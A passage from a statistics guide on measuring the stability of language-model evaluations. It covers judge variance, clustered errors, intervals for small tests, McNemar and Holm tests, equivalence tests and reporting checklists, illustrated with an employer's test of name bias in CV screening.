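A strict judge lowers the scores of all systems alike, so strictness alone does no harm in a comparison. The harm comes from a judge that favours one system over another. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) therefore works with the variance that affects comparisons between systems:

$$\frac{\sigma_{SI}^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_{SJ}^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{SIJ}^2}{IJ}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{IJR}.$$

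The subscript $S$ stands for the system under test. The term $\sigma_{SJ}^2/J$, which reflects judges' leanings towards particular systems, does not depend on the number of items, so a tester with a single judge cannot reduce it by adding more items.

Anand collected 350,000 judgements, scored from 0 to 5, from nine judges on four sets of items. Most of the sets had replies from 42 systems. With 30 items, one judge and one run, a difference between two systems had to be at least 0.58 to 1.24 points to be significant, depending on the set. Even with unlimited items, the threshold would be 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. Most of those papers used other tests, so the thresholds don't strictly apply to them. However, 17 of the papers used MT-Bench, one of the four sets, and all 17 improvements were below its threshold.

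The number of judges a test needs depends heavily on which judges it uses. Anand aimed for a reliability of 0.8, meaning that real differences between systems make up 80% of the variance that matters for comparing them. With 30 MT-Bench items, this would take 25 judges like the nine in the study, which included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. It would take only five judges like the six current ones. Better instructions also helped, at no extra cost per call. In a separate comparison, MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and model answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

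Anand's title refers to a different remedy, asking the judge to pick the better of two replies instead of giving a score. One judge was then enough for a reliability above 0.9, and Anand concludes that the limit on single judges applies to scoring, not to judging in general.

This conclusion needs a qualification, because reliability is high whenever the systems are easy to tell apart. The 11 systems in this part of the study ranged from GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, to the far newer GPT-5.4 mini. Anand's estimate of $\sigma_{SJ}^2$ is 0.0011, so even with unlimited items a single judge could not distinguish two systems whose win rates differ by less than

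$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} = 0.09,$$

or 9 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points. Anand attributes the difficulty of detecting such gains to tests with only a few hundred items, but by these figures more items would barely help, and a second judge would do more. The method also introduces position bias, which gave the system shown first an advantage of 8.6 points, so the tester has to run both orders.

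### When items are not independent

The formulas above treat every item as an independent draw. Many tests break this assumption because their items are variants of one template or come from the same document or software project. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with the templates from *GSM-Symbolic*. A small mathematics model answered repeated random samples of 100 arithmetic problems. The standard deviation of its score across samples was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

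Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance between problems that comes from differences between sources, and let $m$ be the number of problems per source. Compared with independent problems, the variance of the score grows by the *design effect*,

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For these templates $\rho$ was about 0.74. Ten variants per template therefore give a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems contain about as much information as 13 independent ones. With 20 templates, going from five to ten variants of each doubles the number of problems but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

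The square root of 7.7 is 2.8, but the standard deviation rose by a factor of about 3.5. The difference arises because each draw of 100 different templates came from a pool of only 250, so the draws overlapped and their scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. Qiu's full formula allows for the limited pool and predicted the rise almost exactly. A tester who wants to generalise beyond the pool should use 2.8.

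The source of the tasks matters less when tasks from the same source are less alike. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 software projects, $\rho$ was only about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Results from three earlier systems were enough to predict this increase for a typical new system, so a tester with old results may not need a pilot.

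The same reasoning applies to perturbation tests. A tester who puts 50 different names on one CV should count it as one CV, not 50 applicants, when deciding how widely the result applies.

### Why the advice differs

None of these findings contradict each other. They concern different scores, and a different variance is the hardest to reduce in each case.

| Study | What the tester wants to know | Limiting part | Where to spend more |
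|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | one model's score on program tests | differences between problems | new problems |
| Wang | difference between two models on the same questions | repeat noise | repeated runs |
| Messing | average safety score from model judges | differences between judges | more judges |
| Anand | difference between systems scored by a judge | judges' leanings towards particular systems | more judges, or a better scoring method |
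| Qiu | score on problems from shared templates | differences between templates | new templates |

Cost matters as well as variance. If writing and checking a new problem costs $c_p$ and a model call costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per problem is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2\,c_p}{\sigma_I^2\,c_g}}.$$

If new problems cost nothing, one run per problem is best. With the variances in their data, five runs per problem are best when a problem costs as much as 88 calls. The exact number is not critical, because if a problem cost a tenth as much, five runs would give an interval only 9% wider than the best design.

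### Many wordings at lower cost

Testing every item under dozens of wordings is expensive, and two methods reduce the number of calls in different ways. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval, which gives each wording only a few of the items and estimates the missing results. It borrows a model from school testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the quality of the wording, $\theta_i$, and the difficulty of the question, $\beta_j$:

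$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

If $\theta_i$ is 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The program chooses pairs of wordings and questions so that each wording and each question appears about equally often. It then fits the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$, predicts the results of the untested pairs and calculates a score for every wording. More elaborate versions also use features of the text, so that similar wordings get similar estimates.

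The method estimates the whole spread of scores. The median describes a typical wording, while the lowest 5% shows what users with poor prompts might get. On MMLU, with 100 wordings, the method estimated this spread accurately with as many calls as running two wordings in full. The paper's conclusion gives a range of two to four wordings across several benchmarks. Estimating the median took only 200 calls, or two questions per wording. Estimates for the best and worst wordings took more, as expected with so few questions for each.

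The basic model assumes that a good wording helps with every question, but in Sadrieh's thesis the effect of a paraphrase depended heavily on the question. This has little effect on a wording's average score, because the differences partly cancel out over many questions, but it makes the filled-in results poor evidence about whether a particular answer would flip.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, take the other route and run all the items under a limited number of wordings. Their method works out how many are enough:

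1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. They suggest one percentage point and 10%.
2. List the changes that should keep the meaning, such as new instructions, layouts and orders of examples.
3. Run one fairly cheap model on 100 random versions of the test. Then draw many smaller sets from those 100, and find the smallest size at which the average almost always stays within the margin.
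4. Run every model under test on that number of versions, and report the spread as well as the average.

If scores under different prompt versions have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of about 25 versions is within one point of the true average 90% of the time. The number of versions needed varied between benchmarks and models. A small Llama model needed at least as many versions as a larger one from the same family, so Lior and colleagues suggest using small models to plan tests of large ones, though one pair of related models is weak evidence for a general rule.

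The method treats the 100 versions as if no others existed, so the apparent error falls to zero as the smaller sets approach 100, and the estimate is too low when scores vary a lot. Lior and colleagues also apply the 0.01 margin to the variance of the scores, where it has almost no effect. A standard deviation of 3 points is a variance of 0.0009, less than a tenth of the margin. A tester who wants to know how much scores vary between wordings needs a separate, much stricter target.

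The one-point margin also accounts only for the choice of wording. GPQA Diamond, one of the three benchmarks in the study, has 198 questions, and at 50% accuracy the choice of questions alone can add a margin of up to 7 points either way. Reducing the wording error to one point would therefore add little precision to a claim about new questions.

### A procedure

A tester can combine these results in four steps, illustrated here with the employer's test of a new name. The employer wants to know whether the name lowers the invitation rate by four points or more across applicants and reasonable wordings of the prompt.

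A pilot should vary everything that the claim covers and repeat each prompt at least twice, because a single run can't show how much the results vary between repeats. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems were enough to roughly estimate what repetition could gain on the other half. The number of wordings matters more than the number of runs. With four wordings, the true standard deviation between wordings could be anywhere from about half to almost four times the estimate. With ten, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times. The employer could use 20 CVs, ten wordings, two names and two runs, which makes 800 calls.

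The tester also has to check that each repeat is a newly generated reply. In Anand's study, the service relaying the calls had stored earlier replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. Without the reply identifiers in the logs, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

Calculating repeat noise for each item and then averaging gives a much more precise estimate than comparing the total scores of a few complete runs. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the per-question estimate is about 500 times smaller.

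The average for each item still contains some noise from the repeated runs, which the tester has to subtract from the variance between items. If three-run averages have a variance of 0.17 between CVs and the run variance is 0.06, the item variance is $0.17 - 0.06/3 = 0.15$. The correction matters most in paired comparisons, where the item variance is small. When Wang left it out for two models with five runs per question, the estimate of item-sampling noise was off by about 70%. Standard software for mixed models can estimate all the variances together.

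**Allocate the calls.** Because the employer compares two names on the same CVs, the relevant variances are those of the difference between the names. Suppose the effect of the name has a variance of 0.02 between CVs and 0.0001 between wordings, with an interaction of 0.01, and that the run variance is 0.12 for the two names together. Detecting four points with 80% power requires a standard error of $4/2.8$, or about 1.4 points. With 300 CVs, four wordings and one run, the variance is

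$$\frac{0.02}{300}+\frac{0.0001}{4}+\frac{0.01}{1200}+\frac{0.12}{1200} = 0.0002,$$

which gives a standard error of 1.4 points for 2,400 calls. Using one wording and four runs would cost the same but could only detect a difference of about five points.

The pilot adds a third to the cost, which may seem a lot for a single test. Qiu's pilot on the arithmetic templates used more calls than one full evaluation, and he concludes that such a pilot is worthwhile only if the tester reuses its estimates. An employer who checks every new version of a model could use the results of each test to plan the next one.

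The simplest stopping rule is to set the number of calls in advance and look at the result only at the end. If there is no real effect, a tester who checks after each fifth of the planned calls and stops at the first significant result ($p < 0.05$) will report an effect about 14% of the time instead of 5%. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can use a stricter threshold at all five checks, such as $p < 0.016$.

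The rule should also cover running out of money, as happened in Abdullah X's surname study. The employer can prepare by running the test in complete blocks, for example 50 CVs with both names and all four wordings. If the money runs out after four blocks, the test still has a balanced set of 200 CVs, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect rises from four points to a little under five.

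## What must a stability report state?

A stability report must show how much of a result could be due to chance and whether the result applies beyond the items and prompts tested. A common mistake that obscures both is to run each of 100 items 50 times and treat the 5,000 results as independent observations. This makes the margin of error far too small for any claim about new items.

### Why 5,000 results can amount to 100

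Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, with a variance of 0.15 between items and 0.06 between runs, the same invented figures used earlier. The standard error of the average then depends on what the tester wants to claim.

| Calculation | Standard error | What it is valid for |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{0.21/5000}$ | 0.65 points | 5,000 different items, run once each |
| $\sqrt{0.15/100+0.06/5000}$ | 3.9 points | new items like these 100 |
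| $\sqrt{0.06/5000}$ | 0.35 points | these 100 items only |

The mistaken figure of 0.65 points is one sixth of the correct figure for new items and almost twice the correct figure for the 100 items themselves. Both targets are legitimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report has to state which one it means.

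For claims about new items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*. Let $s_{ic}$ be the mark for result $i$ in group $c$, $\bar s$ the overall average and $n$ the total number of results. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring the total. These deviations mostly cancel if the results in a group are unrelated, but they accumulate and increase the standard error if the results are alike.

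Suppose a model answers four items ten times each and is right 10, 10, 8 and 0 times. The average is seven out of ten, or 70%, so the items deviate from it by +3, +3, +1 and −7. The squares of these deviations add up to 68, so the standard error is $\sqrt{68}/40 \approx 0.21$, or 21 percentage points. Treating the 40 results as independent would give 7 points. When every item has the same number of trials, it is easier to average the trials on each item and calculate the ordinary standard error of those averages, which gives nearly the same answer. Here the result is 24 points, which is slightly higher because the ordinary formula also corrects for the small number of items.

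Items can themselves come in groups. Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times for MGSM, which repeats the same arithmetic problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. The tester should cluster by the largest unit that the results share, so 50 trials on each of ten questions about one passage form a single group of 500 results. Miller also suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

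Clustering by item doesn't account for variation due to the choice of wording. A claim that extends to wordings beyond those tested therefore needs either the earlier formula, which has separate terms for items and wordings, or a mixed model that estimates both.

#### Resampling whole items

Some statistics, such as the difference between two flip rates, have no convenient formula. A tester can use a bootstrap instead, as long as it resamples items and not single results:

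1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every trial and every variant of each drawn item together.
3. Calculate the statistic, and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Qiu tested how reliable a 95% interval is when problems come from shared templates. He repeatedly drew samples of 100 arithmetic problems and counted how often the interval contained the score on the full pool.

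| Design | Interval that ignores templates | Bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 51% | 85% |

Resampling templates corrects most of the error in the intervals, but ten templates are too few. On programming tasks from just two software projects, intervals from a bootstrap of whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because resampling a single project always returns the same project. Qiu got better results by estimating the similarity within templates from a separate pilot and widening the ordinary interval to match. The widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time for average accuracy, but only 76% in the worst case for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

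### Intervals for small tests

The ordinary margin of error relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that an average over many observations approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is modest, but it was much larger in smaller tests. The ordinary bootstrap also did badly.

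They recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate that would make the observed rate $\hat p$ unsurprising:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

The *Bayesian interval* starts from the assumption that all accuracies from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After $S$ right answers to $n$ questions, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$, and the interval contains its middle 95%. The two give nearly the same result:

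| Right answers | Ordinary formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups. Clustered standard errors were too small when there were few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct intervals. This comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulation drew its true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct intervals on average. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than the ordinary ones. The Wilson interval did not have this advantage in the simulation with independent questions, so its success there is better evidence.

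Miller recommends the bell-curve formulas, and Bowyer and colleagues reject them for small tests, so they don't conflict for a test with a thousand items. For a test with 50, a report can use a Wilson or Bayesian interval with no extra work. The $n$ in either formula has to be the number of independent observations. With 100 items and 50 trials each, entering 5,000 would wrongly count repeated trials of the same item as independent.

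### From 22 changed answers to a statement

Suppose a tester puts 100 yes-or-no questions to a model once with the original prompt and once after a perturbation.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 55 | 15 |
| **Wrong before** | 7 | 23 |

Accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, a net fall of 8 points, but the flip rate was 22% (Wilson interval 15% to 31%).

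The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the net fall could be chance. It uses only the 22 items that changed. If the perturbation has no net effect, each of these is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{22}{k}\frac{1}{2^{22}} = 0.13.$$

Chance would produce such a split about one time in eight, so the fall is not significant at the usual 5% level. This is a long way from showing that the perturbation is harmless. The standard error of the net change is

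$$\frac{\sqrt{15+7-(15-7)^2/100}}{100} = 0.046,$$

so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 17 points to a gain of 1.

Readers need the item-level results to run the test, because the same two accuracy figures can give very different values of $p$. If eight items had gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, accuracy would also have fallen from 70% to 62%, but $p$ would be 0.008. If 30 items had gone from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, the accuracy figures would be the same, but $p$ would be about 0.33.

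None of these numbers shows whether 22 flips are more than the model would produce with an unchanged prompt. Suppose two identical calls disagree on 18 of the 100 items. The perturbation then adds an estimated four percentage points to the flip rate, plus or minus about 11, so it may have added nothing. The McNemar test doesn't depend on this comparison in the same way, because noise between repeated calls changes answers equally often in both directions.

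An exception arises when testers perturb only the items that a model got right at first, because every flip is then a loss. If the model answers each of these items correctly 80% of the time, accuracy will drop from 100% to 80% on the second call even if the prompt is the same. Testers can measure this drop by running the unchanged prompt again on the selected items, then subtract it from the drop measured with the perturbed prompt.

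A complete statement of the result might read: "Accuracy fell by 8 points, from 70% to 62% (95% interval: from a 17-point fall to a 1-point gain; exact McNemar p = 0.13; 100 items). Answers changed on 22 items, compared with 18 between identical calls. The test was too small to show whether the perturbation has an effect."

The McNemar test takes one result per item and version. If each version of an item is run 50 times, the tester should calculate the share of right answers for each version, subtract one share from the other, and analyze the resulting 100 differences, one per item. Miller recommends reporting the average difference, its standard error, and the correlation between the two sets of scores, which lets readers check how much pairing reduced the standard error.

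### Several perturbations at once

A tester who tries many perturbations will probably find a significant effect even if none exists. Brittlebench, for example, uses 15 perturbations. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Holm's* method keeps the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose five perturbations give these results:

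| Perturbation | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant by Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | yes |
| Reversed options | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | yes |
| New layout | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | no |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | no |
| New name | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.050 | no |

Without a correction, four of the five results would count as significant. The Bonferroni correction leaves one significant, and the Holm correction leaves two. The number of tests has to include every perturbation the tester tried, not just those in the final report.

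Both methods remain valid when the tests are related, as they are when every perturbation is compared with the same run of the original prompt. But if that run happened to score unusually high, all the perturbations will seem harmful, so false alarms tend to occur in groups. Running the original prompt several times makes this less likely.

A p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. If 1,100 of 10,000 items turn from right to wrong and 1,000 from wrong to right, $p$ is about 0.03, although accuracy falls by only one percentage point. In the example with 100 items, accuracy fell by eight points, but the fall was not significant. A report therefore needs to state the effect, with an interval, in units that matter to its readers, such as percentage points or lost invitations. The ratio of flips in the two directions is also useful (15 to 7, or 2.1, in the 100-item example).

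### Showing that a model is stable

Suppose another perturbation turns six answers from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The net change is zero and $p$ is 1, but the test doesn't show that average accuracy is stable, because with 100 items the true change could easily be 5 points in either direction.

An *equivalence test*, like the one in Abdullah X's surname study, puts the burden of proof on the claim of stability. Before seeing the data, the tester chooses the largest change that would not matter, say 3 points. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to check whether the results rule out a fall of 3 points or more and a gain of 3 points or more. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3. In the example, the interval runs from −5.7 to +5.7, so the results do not support the claim of stability.

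If 12% of answers flip and the true net change is zero, the test needs about 1,140 items for an 80% chance of success. Supporting a claim of stability therefore takes many items, and the number needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

The margin must depend on how the model will be used. A difference of three percentage points may be trivial in a quiz, but for an employer with 10,000 applicants it means 300 more or fewer invitations. A report must also say whether the average or the individual answers are stable. In the example, the average stayed the same even though 12 of the 100 answers changed. A claim that individual answers are stable needs a second margin for how far the flip rate after a prompt change may exceed the flip rate between identical calls.

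### Which summary to report

Suppose ten wordings of a prompt give accuracies of 84, 83, 83, 82, 82, 81, 80, 79, 74 and 62%. The mean is 79%, the median 81.5% and the minimum 62%. Which figure to report first depends on how people will use the model.

| Use | Summary |
|---|---|
| Comparing models across many wordings | mean over wordings, with an interval |
| One fixed prompt in a product | score with that prompt, on items not used to choose it |
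| Customers write their own prompts | the whole distribution and a low quantile, such as the lowest 5% |
| One failure is very costly, or someone may look for a prompt that fails | the worst case, with the number of wordings tried |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice. It suggests using mean accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

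Estimating a low quantile takes more wordings than most tests include. The chance that $P$ randomly chosen wordings include at least one from the worst 5% is $1-0.95^P$. This chance is 40% with ten wordings and reaches 95% only with 59. In the example, 62% is just the lowest of ten scores. The lowest score tends to fall as the tester tries more wordings, so readers can't interpret it without knowing how many were tried.

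A stability report should state how it combines several trials on one item into a score. If the model answers an item correctly in three of five trials, the item scores 0.6 by the mean, 1 by majority vote, 1 if a single success is enough and 0 if all five must succeed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to name the method because it changes what the test measures.

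### Refusals and unreadable replies

Dropping replies that a scorer can't read may remove the effect under study. Suppose that in six of the 15 items that went from right to wrong in the main example, the model refused to answer or wrote a reply in which the scorer found no "yes" or "no". Without these six items, 94 remain, with nine losses and seven gains. The net fall shrinks from 8 points to 2, so a perturbation that made the model refuse appears to have little effect.

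A report should list right answers, wrong answers, refusals and unreadable replies separately for every version of the prompt. It should count failed calls, such as those caused by an overloaded server, in a separate column and state the rule for repeating them. Repeating a call until the reply is readable hides failures that a user would see.

The government network recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed runs, to find formatting errors and subtle refusals. For larger tests, it suggests searching for typical refusal phrases or using a language model to sort the replies, after checking a sample of the results against human labels.

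### What published guidance asks for

Incomplete reports are common. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 85 conference papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of those 18 were complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results. The paper also cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64% of which reported a single pass without controlling for randomness.

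Guidelines by 22 researchers separate what a study *must* report from what it *should*. Studies must give the model's name, version and configuration and the date of the experiment. They must publish every prompt, including any templates and the rules for filling them in. If the prompts went through several versions, studies should explain how the final one was chosen. Where possible, they should also include a model with public weights, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model, which can prevent others from repeating the study.

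A report needs to explain its settings as well as list them. Baltes and colleagues say that researchers who choose temperature zero for reproducibility should state this reason. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes what the test measures. For example, if a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across true-or-false questions, its average score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, which is right on 75% of the questions.

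The government network goes further on procedure, asking evaluators to run several trials per item, keep the full logs of the model and any judge, and try out prompts on items outside the final test. It describes it as best practice to preregister experiments, which means settling and approving them before testing begins. Otherwise, a tester with three ways to treat refusals, two scorers and two summaries has 12 possible results and can pick the most striking.

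In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft guide for comment, with one of its three parts on analysing and reporting results. In its February report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to state the assumptions behind their analysis. It also demonstrates a mixed model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to repeats of the same question were more consistent on the table task, but the table questions differed more from one another, which the average alone would not have shown. NIST notes that mixed models often give narrower intervals than simpler methods but rest on more assumptions.

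A stability report must also state what its error bars represent. The checklist for authors in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes what kind of variation an error bar covers, how the researchers calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. If ten wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of their mean is about 1 point, so an unlabeled "± 3" and an unlabeled "± 1" could describe the same data.

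This guidance mostly concerns ordinary benchmark scores. A report on a perturbation test must also state how the tester made the variants and what baseline they were compared with, because the whole apparent effect can come from a faulty paraphrase or from random variation that repeated trials would have revealed.

### A checklist

The right-hand column shows what the employer's report on the test of applicants' names could contain. The details are invented.

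| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and target | whether the name lowers the invitation rate by four points or more, across new applicants and reasonable wordings |
| Model and dates | full version name, provider, and first and last day of the calls |
| Settings | temperature, reasoning effort, length limit, seed if any, and which of these the provider fixes |
| Prompts | the full text of all four wordings, with the system prompt and the code that inserts each CV |
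| Variants | ten names per group, matched for how common they are; two people checked that nothing else in the CV changed |
| Numbers | 300 CVs, four wordings, two names per CV and one run, or 2,400 calls |
| Baselines | repeats of the unchanged prompt, and swaps between names from the same group |
| Scorer | the rule that finds the verdict, and its agreement with people on 200 replies |
| Exclusions | refusals, unreadable replies and failed calls, counted separately for each name |
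| Analysis | difference in invitation rates with an interval that allows for CVs, names and wordings; flip rates beside it; Holm's method for any further comparisons |
| Fixed in advance | a dated plan with the margin, the stopping rule and the main summary, and a list of later departures from it |
| Data | one row per call, with CV, wording, name, run, raw reply and recorded verdict |

The last row is the most useful for correcting mistakes in the others. If the report releases one record per call, a reader can cluster the results correctly, score the refusals differently or run the McNemar test that the report left out. The employer can't publish real CVs, but it can replace each one with an ID number and release the verdicts.
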